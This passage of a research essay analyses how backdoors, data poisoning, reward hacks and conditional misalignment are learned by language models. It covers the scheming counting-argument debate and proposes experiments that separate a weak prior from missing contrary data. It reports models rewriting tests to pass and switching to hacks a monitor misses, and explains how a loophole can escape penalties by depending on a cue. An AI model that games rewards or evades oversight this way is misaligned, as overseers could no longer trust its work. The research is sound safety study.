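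Further training allowed a direct comparison between data that omits the planted falsehoods and data that contradicts them. In one version of the experiment, the training data included false statements about some countries' capitals alongside the true ones. After 2,048 more updates on text that didn't mention those countries, the number of prompts on which the model gave the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The same number of updates on true statements brought preference for the true capital to 98.8%. The true statements came last, as the contrary data did when backdoors were removed, so recency probably helped.

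The correction didn't fully repair the models in another version, where false statements had replaced the true ones. It restored the true capitals on at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the models then picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. Unpoisoned models with the same further training did so in 88.4%. Where true and false statements had appeared side by side, the corrected models still won 82.7% of games. Including the true statements from the start may have prevented lasting damage, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

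Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Of the model's 36 answers about the fires, 15 included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers included the posts' figure of 183 arrests. The general claim therefore carried over to new questions more often than the exact figure, which a memorised post would have supplied.

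### Wrong labels and memorised exceptions

Image classifiers offer an older and simpler case of conflicting data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly relabelled the 50,000 training images in a standard data set, and ordinary networks learned every label. The networks did no better than chance on new images, because the labels followed no rule and the networks could only memorise individual examples.

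The same year, David Rolnick and colleagues found that networks could learn the true pattern even when less than 1% of the training examples had trustworthy labels. They added 100 randomly labelled copies of each image of a handwritten digit for every correctly labelled one, and a network still classified over 90% of new images correctly. The random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, so each image received about ten labels for every digit, including the right one, and the clean label brought the right one to about eleven. A network that picks the most common label therefore gets it right, provided that it has enough data to detect such a small lead.

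Unlike random errors, an attacker's examples reinforce one another when they follow a rule, so a hundred labels that were all "seven" would have had a very different effect.

The prior makes the difference between memorising and adopting a rule sharper. There are $C^n$ ways to assign $C$ possible labels to $n$ images. Their prior probabilities add up to 1, so they average $C^{-n}$, and a typical random assignment has a prior gap of about

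$$n\log C .$$

For 50,000 images and ten labels, memorising has a prior gap of about 115,000 nats to overcome. Each label supplies at most 2.3 nats of evidence against blind guessing, so the evidence for memorising is just enough to offset this gap. A rule that covers many examples has to overcome its gap only once, while every example it covers adds evidence. The total evidence can therefore exceed the gap by a wide margin, and the rule can then apply to new inputs.

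As with backdoors, fitting the random labels is no sign of a weak prior, since the assignment started with a probability of around $e^{-115{,}000}$.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) extends this to language models trained on each problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would put half its probability on the correct answers. Many earlier experiments made models look more truthful than that because they compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer. If the errors are split evenly among ten forms, each has only 5% of the probability, so the correct answer is more likely than any one of them at 50%, even if the model has no preference for truth.

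With this artefact removed, the result depended on whether the model could predict the errors. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answers' share was about 55% when the model could not predict the errors and about 43% when the wrong answers followed a learnable rule. Both figures are close to the 50% that the ratio formula predicts for equal numbers of opposing examples. The prior shifts the result by a few points, and the shift can be towards the falsehood when the errors are systematic.

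### Counting the counterexamples to a shortcut

A shortcut is an easily detected feature that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't what the task is about. For example, when two sentences share many words, the second often follows from the first, so a network may learn to check for shared words and ignore the meaning, even without an attacker. Examples where the shortcut gives the correct answer fit both rules, so they don't distinguish between them. Examples where it gives the wrong answer are evidence against the shortcut, and a researcher can control how many of these the training data contains.

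Such an experiment works like a dose-response trial. Suppose that a share $r$ of $N$ training examples contradict the shortcut. The intended rule gets all of them right, and the best the shortcut can do is to predict its own answer with probability $1-r$. The evidence for the intended rule is then

$$N\left[r\log\frac1r+(1-r)\log\frac1{1-r}\right].$$

With 10,000 examples, this comes to about 79 nats for 10 counterexamples, 560 for 100 and 3,250 for 1,000. If a network kept the shortcut with 10 counterexamples and dropped it with 100, a Bayesian reasoner that did the same would have a prior preference for the shortcut of between 79 and 560 nats. As with failed backdoor attacks, the lower limit is reliable only if the network was trained for enough updates.

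The test has to use new inputs on which the shortcut is wrong. A network can follow the shortcut in general and memorise the exceptions. It then makes no training errors and looks as though it has learned the task.

Lovering and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off in pretrained language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), they found that a feature's influence on the model's decisions is predicted by its extractability (how easily it can be read from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning) together with the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data. Extractability acts as the prior here. The 2023 paper found the same bias towards easily extracted features when the fine-tuning used reinforcement learning.

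A network's prior preference for a feature sometimes outweighs how well that feature predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which image models relied on a feature with a simple, linear relation to the label even though a more complicated one predicted it better. When two features predicted the label equally well, the models usually favoured the one that was easier to read from the untrained network. This second result is rare evidence of a prior that doesn't come from earlier data.

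Counterexamples don't necessarily remove a shortcut from the network. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) trained small networks on data in which a shortcut agreed with the label at varying rates, down to chance. Irrelevant features, such as exclamation marks, became harder to read from the networks' internal activity as they agreed with the label less often. Features that matter in some contexts remained easy to read even when they no longer predicted the label. A network may therefore stop relying on a feature while still detecting it, in which case its internal activity is a poor guide to which rule it has adopted.

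### Damage to ordinary text

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how much poisoned data harms a model's predictions on clean text. They compared poisoned language models with unpoisoned ones of the same size and training, and used larger poisoned shares than backdoor attacks do. The relative rise in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

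$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^a .$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and the length of training.

A smooth model would make it 2. Take a single parameter $\theta$, with a clean loss of $\tfrac12h\theta^2$ that is lowest at zero, and poisoned data that pull the parameter upwards with strength $g$. For a small share of poison, the combined loss is lowest near

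$$\theta=\frac{\varepsilon g}{h},$$

so the parameter moves in proportion to $\varepsilon$. But the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, and its rise is

$$\tfrac12h\theta^2=\frac{\varepsilon^2g^2}{2h}.$$

Ten times as much poison would do a hundred times the damage. The same argument holds for any number of parameters if the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction.

Halder and colleagues suggest that real training breaks the rule because the loss is nearly flat in very many directions. Dividing by a tiny $h$ makes the shift huge, and only the short length of training limits it. They solved a simplified regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal, and found two different values of the exponent $a$. In one representative case, $a$ is 1 when every parameter has plenty of clean data and 0.5 when each has only a few clean examples. Cutting the poison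 a hundredfold reduces the damage a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second.

The reason resembles the difference between clean data that contradicts a planted behaviour and clean data that is silent about it. With plenty of clean data, poison reaches every parameter but is diluted. When clean examples are scarce, most parameters receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can throw a parameter far off because there is little to outweigh it. The link between this model and language models is still a hypothesis. The power law also measures general damage, not whether a network adopts a planted rule. Random text, for example, can raise perplexity without teaching any rule.

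The table sets out the cases by the amount of contrary data, from least to most where the amounts can be compared.

| Case | Contrary data | What governed success | Effect on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company preferences (Graf and colleagues) | Very little | Mainly the number of poisoned tokens | Partial spread to new questions |
| Comparisons of products and facts (Zhang and colleagues) | Little for products, more for facts | Unknown, as only one rate was tested | Spread to new wordings |
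| Implanted facts (Slocum and colleagues) | None in fine-tuning, from none to a great deal in pretraining | Prior plausibility, and the number and variety of documents | Wide spread, but fragile for egregious facts |
| False capitals (Tian and Rizoiu) | A great deal in pretraining, varied in fine-tuning | Whether later training contradicted them | Spread to direct questions, little to decisions |
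| Medical misinformation (Alber and colleagues) | Probably substantial, but unmeasured | Unknown from a single rate | More harmful completions |
| Contradicted shortcuts (Lovering and colleagues) | Set by the researcher | Ease of extraction against the share of counterexamples | The shortcut or the intended rule spreads |
| Correct and corrupted answers in pairs | Equal to the planted data | The one-to-one ratio, tilted by how predictable the errors were | Not a test of a single planted rule |
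| Random labels (Rolnick and colleagues) | One clean label to 100 random ones | Which label was most common | The true pattern spreads |
| Damage to clean text (Halder and colleagues) | Most of the training data | A power of the poisoned share | General damage, with no planted rule measured |

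## How far does the ease of planting backdoors carry over to loopholes?

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote or chose the examples that taught the unwanted behaviour. With a loophole, the model comes across the behaviour on its own, and training makes it more common because it scores well. Researchers call this reward hacking. It mostly happens in reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own attempts at a task and training reinforces those that earn a high reward.

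*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacks into two overlapping groups. Some exploit a flawed reward, which is given for behaviour its designers didn't want. Others exploit a gap in the training environment, such as a bug that lets the model skip the task. Either kind of flaw may affect only some of the training tasks, so the model can gain reward by using a trick on one task and lose reward by using it on another.

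What backdoor results imply about an unwanted behaviour depends on whether training contains examples for it, examples against it, both or neither. In the table, $G$ is the behaviour's prior gap, $n_+$ is the number of examples for it, each worth $e_+$ nats, and $n_-$ is the number of examples against it, each worth $e_-$ nats.

| Behaviour | Examples for | Examples against | Log odds of the behaviour | What backdoor results show |
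|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Yes | None | $-G+n_+e_+$ | An upper limit on $G$ |
| Unplanted behaviour that differs only on inputs training never produces | None | None | $-G$ | That networks can learn such rules, with an upper limit on $G$ for rules like the planted one |
| Loophole that training rewards on some tasks and penalises on others | Yes | Yes | $-G+n_+e_+-n_-e_-$ | Something about the price of tying the loophole to a cue |
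| Behaviour that training only penalises | None | Yes | $-G-n_-e_-$ | Little, except how fast opposing examples can remove a behaviour |

### A hidden behaviour that nobody planted

Suppose a model behaves well throughout training but would misbehave in some situation that training never produces. The training data neither reinforce nor discourage that misbehaviour, just as clean data neither reinforce nor discourage a backdoor. But the model learns a backdoor entirely from poisoned examples, which are missing in this case.

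By the lower of the two earlier estimates, the gibberish attack would have succeeded whether the planted rule's prior gap was 3,450 nats or only 2. Without the poisoned documents, the rule's odds would be about 1 to 10¹⁵⁰⁰ in the first case and about 1 to 7 in the second.

When the training data are silent about a situation, the model should keep whatever tendency it had before. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents solving programming tasks, after removing every record that contained a reward hack. They then told the model to look for ways to cheat, a situation the remaining records didn't cover. It hacked about 30% of 99 new tasks, roughly the same as before the fine-tuning. But they trained only one such model, and following an instruction to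 cheat is hardly a hidden behaviour.

### The dispute over counting

Without data, some people have tried to estimate the prior by argument. The hidden behaviour that worries them most is scheming, in which an AI pretends during training to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out the "counting argument" for expecting it. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now would help it pursue that goal later. So more of the possible models that score well are schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

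Carlsmith doesn't fully trust this version. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may eat at the only Mexican restaurant in a town with ten Chinese ones, and training may likewise favor one class of model regardless of the numbers. Even a very large count can also take little selection to overcome. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of training can halve the number of candidates, 100 steps are enough. That is about 69 nats, roughly the evidence that eight poisoned documents supply at 9 nats each. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which holds that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone finds a good reason to dismiss it.

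The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected both versions with a parody. There are 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000. A network that learns the sums of 992 of these pairs could in principle give any answers for the rest. More than 10^430,000,000 functions fit the 992 examples, and almost none of them give correct sums for the other pairs. The counting argument therefore implies that training should produce a network that can't add, but real networks do generalise to new sums.

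They blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour one, because its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. They also think what we know about networks counts against scheming. Networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input does, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it can get away with scheming. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

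In reply, Carlsmith granted that his reasoning would also have made people worry about overfitting, but he thought that worry would have been reasonable before anyone had looked. By analogy, if Bob goes golfing in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn little about where he will eat. The success of ordinary training would be evidence against schemers only if someone identified what training favours in networks that generalise and showed that schemers lack it. Carlsmith didn't think it obvious that they do, since a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. He also said that direct evidence about what training favours would matter much more than any count.

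Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted every function equally, whereas his version of the argument gives shorter programs more weight. Belrose answered that this weighting is a substantive assumption, and that nobody had shown that it holds for neural networks.

Belrose and Pope seem right that we can't learn anything about training just by counting functions, since some functions have vastly more prior weight than others. But the dispute is over how much weight the prior gives to schemers, and the parody doesn't establish that. Backdoor experiments put only a loose upper limit on the prior weight of the rules they test, and those rules may differ a great deal from scheming.

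Counting does matter in one respect, because a backdoor experiment tests one particular trigger, while an unplanted behaviour could use any. If triggers are three tokens long and the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, there are 8 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers, and specifying one takes 36.6 nats under a prior that treats them all alike. Suppose the rule for each trigger trails the ordinary rule by 40 nats. Any one of these rules then has negligible weight, but together they trail by only 3.4 nats, or odds of about one to 29. If the gap for each is 400 nats, together they still trail by more than 360. The count therefore matters a great deal if most of the gap comes from the choice of trigger, and hardly at all otherwise.

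The backdoor experiments do seem to show at least that hidden behaviours are reachable. Networks have room for such rules, and gradient descent can get to them from an ordinary starting point. A bias against sharp changes in behaviour, such as Belrose and Pope describe, evidently doesn't make these rules impossible to learn. But Huang and colleagues' bad solutions were reachable too, and ordinary training didn't end up there. The reward pushes a model towards a loophole, whereas nothing in the training data pushes it towards a hidden behaviour that nobody planted.

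### How a loophole can escape its penalties

Suppose a coding model can pass tests by rewriting them instead of fixing the program. In 200 episodes (attempts at a task), the grader runs only the tests that the model can edit, so the trick earns a reward. In another 300, the grader also runs a hidden set of tests and penalises the trick. Suppose each episode supplies one nat of evidence for or against the trick, and assume for simplicity that the trick has no prior gap.

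"Always rewrite the tests" gains 200 nats and loses 300, so it trails honest work by 100. But suppose some feature of the prompt marks the tasks where rewriting the tests gains nats. The rule "rewrite the tests if that feature is present, and otherwise do the work" gains the same 200 nats and loses none. If adding the condition lowers the rule's log prior by 40 nats, the rule still beats honest work by 160.

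The best argument for carrying backdoor results over to loopholes is that a loophole with plenty of evidence against it can become a conditional behaviour, which that evidence no longer counts against. If the developers increased the 300 penalties to 3,000, the conditional rule would still lead by 160, as long as no penalty fell on an episode with the cue. The extra penalties could even help it, much as contrasting clean data helped tie a trait to its trigger in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues. Penalties on episodes with the cue would count in full, so another 160 of those would bring the two rules level. Fewer might be enough, given how quickly opposing examples removed planted backdoors.

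The escape fails if the model can't learn a cue that separates the rewarded episodes from the penalised ones. Let $p$ be the share of rewarded episodes that contain the cue, $f$ the share of penalised episodes that contain it, and $K$ its price in nats. At one nat per episode, the conditional rule's lead over honest work is

$$p\,n_+-f\,n_--K .$$

With the numbers from the example, the lead depends on the cue as follows.

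| Rewarded episodes with the cue | Penalised episodes with the cue | Lead over honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 160 |
| 90% | 10% | 110 |
| 70% | 40% | −20 |
| 50% | 50% | −90 |

A cue doesn't have to be perfect, but one that is equally common in both kinds of episode is useless. Developers could use this by making tasks with hidden tests look exactly like tasks without them.

A behaviour that training only penalises can also survive by depending on a cue that is absent from the penalised episodes, provided that the prior already favours the behaviour. Suppose a model's prior favours flattering users over not flattering them by 60 nats, and training penalises flattery by one nat in each of 300 episodes. Flattering everyone then ends up 240 nats behind not flattering. Flattering only when a particular cue is present reduces the prior advantage by 40 nats, but if the cue never occurs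 in those episodes, this behaviour avoids the penalty and stays 20 nats ahead. If the prior doesn't favour a behaviour, adding a cue doesn't help, because training never rewards it. Backdoor experiments can't show which behaviours the prior favours, because researchers usually choose payloads that the model would otherwise almost never produce.

### What backdoors suggest about the price of a cue

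A backdoor's prior gap includes the nats needed for its trigger, so an upper limit on the gap is also an upper limit on the trigger's share. Most attacks give very loose limits. One of the tightest comes from Rando and Tramèr's reward model, where comparisons that supplied, by a rough estimate, just under 100 nats of evidence made the word "SUDO" reverse many of the model's preferences. Even if a cue added 100 nats to the loophole's prior gap, the loophole in the example would beat honest work by 100 nats.

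The cue for a loophole may be much easier for a model to learn than an arbitrary trigger, because the model needs no new machinery to tell code from conversation, or a prompt that contains tests from one that doesn't. But an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in clean text, while nobody arranges the training tasks so that an unambiguous cue marks the ones with a loophole.

Treating each reward as evidence also leaves out how a model discovers the loophole. Like Rando and Tramèr's chat model, it has to try the behaviour before training can reward it. To study reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data that raised its hacking rate to 4.7%, which made it discover hacks more consistently during later training. A model that would try a trick only once in a million attempts probably won't try it at all in 200 episodes. Training would then provide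 none of the 200 nats of evidence in the example, however simple the cue.

### Reward hacks in toy environments

Ward and colleagues also trained a small language model, with 135 million parameters, in six toy environments where only half of the prompts allowed a reward hack. Those prompts differed from the rest in a superficial way that the model could learn. In one environment, the model answered simple questions such as what colour a banana is. It earned a bonus for every "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" in its answer, but only if the question was about colour.

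Training in that environment puts little pressure on a model to learn when the words raise its reward, because it isn't penalized for an "indeed" that earns nothing. Training favors a conditional rule over an unconditional one only if the penalties the conditional rule avoids outweigh the added difficulty of learning the cue. The escape argument therefore requires real penalties as well as a learnable cue.

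A model can also avoid a penalty by switching to another form of the loophole. In the same environments, a monitor flagged some kinds of hack but always missed others, and penalising the flagged hacks taught models to use the kinds it missed. In the banana environment, for example, the monitor didn't flag "indeed", and the penalised model came to use that word consistently. The model doesn't need a cue in the prompt here, because it can put what distinguishes a missed hack from a flagged one into its own answer. The researchers chose environments and monitors in which penalties would have this effect, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related case at Google, where penalising a model's written reasoning reduced its mentions of shortcuts but not necessarily its use of them.

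### Misalignment that depends on the setting

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of teaching a model one narrow bad habit. A model that learns to write insecure code, for instance, may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Several remedies seem to work, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour can survive them in settings that resemble the training data.

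One remedy is to mix in harmless data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0% for that mixture and to 22.3% for one with only 20% insecure code.

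This looks like an example of the escape argument, since the helpful conversations oppose the rule "be malicious everywhere" but are silent about "be malicious when the conversation looks like code". However, the behaviour already depended on code before the conversations were added. In earlier research on GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code, misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The conversations may therefore have removed the general misbehaviour and left some of the misbehaviour tied to code, which is how Dubiński and colleagues explain their results. If they are right, the conversations didn't make the misbehaviour depend on a cue, but they did make it much harder to find.

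Code and conversation differ in almost every respect, so the researchers also tried a less obvious cue. They wrote thousands of recipes and put a poisonous ingredient in every fish or seafood dish, but in no others. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. When asked how to make a quick buck, it gave misaligned answers only if the question mentioned the maritime industry, at a rate of 4.3%. GPT-4.1 separated the two settings less well. Even with 10% poisonous recipes, it gave some misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the sea.

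Another remedy is to train on harmless data afterwards. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, training it on 10,000 helpful conversations brought its rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions close to zero. With the Python instruction, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%. A likelihood calculation would leave the conditional rule unchanged, because the conversations didn't look like code, yet nearly all of the conditional misbehaviour disappeared too. This resembles the way backdoors slowly erode under clean training.

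A third remedy, inoculation prompting, deliberately gives the model a cue. Developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, then remove it afterwards. They hope the model will attribute the behaviour to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with examples that tend to make GPT-4.1 adopt the persona of Hitler. They added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and trained ten models, discarding one in which the method failed. When tested without the instruction, most of the others rarely or never called themselves Hitler. Models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate for the inoculated models was close to 100%.

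This cue must have been easy to learn, since the model already knew how to follow instructions. It was also very loose. The persona appeared in response to "Never adopt any unexpected characters" and to some prompts that shared only a few words with the original instruction. A developer who penalised a loophole only under the exact cue from training might miss other cues that trigger it. But the looseness could also help, because opposing examples for one cue might weaken the behaviour under similar ones.

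The models in these experiments learned from finished examples, whereas a model that learns to reward hack in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, often with written reasoning. Training on a model's own answers and including reasoning both seem to weaken the effect. After inoculated training on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training instruction 11.6% of the time if it had written the wrong answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the wrong answers lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning.

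### Why narrow misbehaviour can be harder to learn

Conditions on a model's behavior are not always easy to learn. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found it surprisingly difficult to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions, but about 40% of its answers to general questions were also misaligned.

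The obvious fix was to add good advice on other subjects, which counts against the broad rule and has no bearing on the narrow one. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. With a smaller share, it didn't learn either rule well. Getting rid of the general misalignment took twelve times as much good advice as bad, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

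The researchers could confine the bad advice to medicine only by directly penalising changes to the model's answers on other subjects. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when they dropped the penalty and continued training, the model returned to broad misalignment. The narrow solution required larger changes to the parameters, fitted the medical examples less well and broke down sooner when the researchers added noise.

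So the medical data weren't quite silent between the two rules, since the broad rule fitted them slightly better. A possible reason came up in the discussion under the post. A model that misbehaves only on medical questions has to recognise them, and whenever it fails to, it gives a very low probability to the bad advice that follows. Suppose it misses one medical question in a hundred and each miss adds 20 nats of loss. Over 6,000 examples, that adds up to 1,200 nats, far more than the 40-nat penalty in the test-rewriting example. One commenter doubted this explanation, because models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical.

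If the explanation is right, many natural cues are harder for a network to learn than backdoor experiments suggest. A trigger such as "SUDO" is either there or not, so a network can recognise it almost perfectly, while the boundary of a subject like medicine is vague. Another commenter reported from experience that changing a model's whole personality takes less data and training than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password. This is an anecdote, but because a password is much like a backdoor trigger, it suggests that making behaviour depend on even a sharp cue takes noticeably more data and training than changing it everywhere.

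In later experiments, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) varied the learning schedule, hoping to reach a different solution. They found no strong run with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. They tested only one narrow fine-tuning task, but the result suggests the same conclusion.

These results are in tension with how easily GPT-4o tied its misbehaviour to code. The difference may be partly because code looks very different from conversation, while medical and financial advice look much alike. GPT-4o also misbehaved on all sorts of subjects when given a coding prompt, so its rule may have combined a broad malicious persona, which is easy to learn, with a cue that is easy to recognise. If so, escape through a loophole would be fairly likely when the cue is sharp, such as a file format, and less likely when it is vague, such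 as a subject.

The data can also contain cues that nobody intended. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a 2026 study of repeated misalignment and realignment, a few good examples initially seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this effect to a difference in response length. When they removed that difference, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. An experimenter who overlooks such a difference could easily misjudge what it takes to remove a behaviour.

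### Reward hacking in production training

The closest of these cases to a real loophole is from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied models that had learned to hack rewards in a realistic reinforcement-learning pipeline at Anthropic. The models also became misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

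The pattern is what we would expect if a behaviour could avoid being trained away by depending on the setting. But the safety training came after the reward hacking, so the models may not have learned a new condition. They may have been misaligned everywhere at first, and the safety training may have corrected only the kind of situation it covered. In that case, the misalignment on agentic tasks survived because the safety data did not cover those tasks, and the result is not evidence of how easily a network learns to make a behaviour depend on a cue.

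The tests also measured wider misalignment, a by-product that training had never rewarded, unlike the hacks themselves. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90% with inoculation prompting, for example by telling the models during training that reward hacking was allowed. Such permission doesn't change whether a hack gets past the grader, so the number of rewarded episodes can't be the only thing that determines how far the misbehaviour spreads.

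## What experiments would tell a weak prior from missing opposition?

Backdoors could be easy to plant because the prior gap is small, or because the clean data never contradict the planted rule. Adding more untriggered text can't distinguish these explanations, since it would have no effect under either. An experiment has to vary how much the training data contradict the rule.

### A grid of three counts

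The payload can be harmless, such as the switch to German. Researchers take ordinary web documents, cut each one at a random point and insert the trigger. A coin toss decides whether the document then continues in German (a poisoned example) or in its original English (an opposing example). Because only chance separates the two sets, the network can't fit both by learning a narrower trigger. A third set of documents contains no trigger.

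The researchers train a model on each combination of the three counts and look for the threshold $n_p^*$. This is the smallest number of poisoned examples at which the model finds German the likelier continuation after the trigger. Setting the planted rule's log odds to zero gives

$$n_p^*=\frac{G}{e_p}+\frac{e_t}{e_p}\,n_t ,$$

where $G$ is the prior gap, $n_t$ the number of opposing examples, and $e_p$ and $e_t$ the nats that each poisoned and each opposing example supplies. This is a straight line. Its intercept is the prior gap, counted in poisoned examples, and its slope is the number of poisoned examples needed to cancel one opposing example. The number of untriggered documents should make no difference.

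The table gives the thresholds for two made-up prior gaps, with 5 nats per triggered example.

| Opposing examples | Threshold if $G$ is 40 nats | Threshold if $G$ is 4,000 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 800 |
| 10 | 18 | 810 |
| 100 | 108 | 900 |

Ten opposing examples more than double the threshold when the gap is small, but raise it by only about 1% when the gap is large. Dividing the intercept by the slope gives $G/e_t$, the number of opposing examples that would hold the backdoor back as strongly as the prior does. This number is 8 for the small gap and 800 for the large one. The evidence in a poisoned document, which made bare counts hard to interpret, cancels out of this ratio.

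A grid with eight levels of poison, five of opposition, three of untriggered text and five random seeds would take 600 training runs, which is a lot for pretraining but manageable for fine-tuning a small model.

### Curved, flat and steep results

The straight line follows from assuming that the network learns one of two fixed rules. If it can also learn a mixed rule that outputs German only some of the time, with the same 40-nat gap, the thresholds in the first column become 8, 11 and about 100. The curve starts at the same intercept but bends towards the line where poisoned and opposing examples are equally common. Under heavy opposition, the threshold depends only on the balance between these examples, not on the prior.

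Only the runs with few or no opposing examples therefore measure the prior. Extrapolating a line back from heavily opposed runs would give an intercept near zero however strong the prior was. The slope also depends on how success is defined. If the backdoor must appear in 90% of sampled outputs, a model that follows the mixed rule needs nine poisoned examples for each opposing one.

If opposing examples did not raise the threshold at all, the first possibility to check would be that the network had memorised them as exceptions. Testing it on new documents with the trigger would show whether it had. If it had not, and the backdoor was still just as strong, missing opposition could not explain why the backdoor was easy to plant.

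A slope much steeper than the evidence predicts would mean that the network unlearns the payload more readily than it learns it. The experiments that removed planted backdoors suggest this, but their opposing examples came last in training, which gave those examples an advantage.

The threshold might also change as untriggered text is added. A rise would suggest wear or indirect opposition from strings that resemble the trigger, while a fall would suggest that clean data had eliminated a rival rule, as it did for Clarke and colleagues. To keep that effect out of the measurement, every run should include the same set of untriggered examples closely matched to the poisoned ones.

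### Does the intercept measure the prior?

Training settings such as the learning rate also affect the intercept. Every successful backdoor sets an upper limit on the prior gap, so the fair figure is the lowest intercept found at any reasonable setting. In the GPT-3.5 runs by Souly and colleagues, that is 20 poisoned examples, not 90.

Researchers can also test the grid by changing the prior on purpose. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that a model has to make its decision function considerably more complex to learn a backdoor, and that it can't do so under strong enough regularisation (a training penalty that keeps the function simple). When the penalty is on the squared size of the weights, it is mathematically the same as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Strengthening the penalty should raise the intercept and leave the slope roughly unchanged. If the grid doesn't detect this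 known change, researchers shouldn't trust it to measure an unknown prior.

The intercept may also depend on whether training changes a network's internal features. Seddik and Seddik trained networks with frozen and with adaptable features on artificial data and three standard image collections. At every share of poisoned data, a weaker trigger was enough for the networks with adaptable features. A low intercept in an ordinary network could therefore come partly from how its features change during training. Running the grid on both kinds of network would show how much.

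### Stranger payloads with equal evidence

The second experiment keeps the clean data silent and varies how unnatural the payload is. Missing opposition can't explain a difference between payloads, because the clean data opposes none of them. But comparing how many poisoned examples each payload needs would be misleading, because each example of a stranger payload also provides more evidence.

If a payload is one fixed string of eight random tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, a prior that treats all such strings alike puts a 98-nat penalty on this one. If the ordinary rule also assigns them equal probability, the first poisoned document provides 98 nats of evidence for the backdoor, which cancels the penalty. Doubling the string's length doubles both the penalty and the evidence, so the number of documents needed hardly changes.

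*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) poisoned FLAN-T5-small, a small language model, while it was learning to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When the poisoned reviews had false labels, poisoning 0.5% of the data, or roughly 17 reviews, made the attack succeed more than 95% of the time. When the labels were correct, the attack needed at least 5%, or about 170 reviews if that share is of the same set. A correct label is weak evidence for the trigger because the ordinary rule already predicts it. If the ordinary rule gives the right label a probability of 84%, 17 false labels supply about 31 nats of evidence and 170 correct ones supply about 30. The two attacks may therefore need about the same amount of evidence, even though one takes ten times as many reviews.

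A better test would use payloads that are equally unlikely under the ordinary rule but differ in how arbitrary they are. One model might learn to continue in German after the trigger. Another might learn to continue in German if the text before the trigger mentions a number, and in French if it doesn't. Each document would provide about the same evidence against the ordinary rule in both cases, but the second rule has an extra condition.

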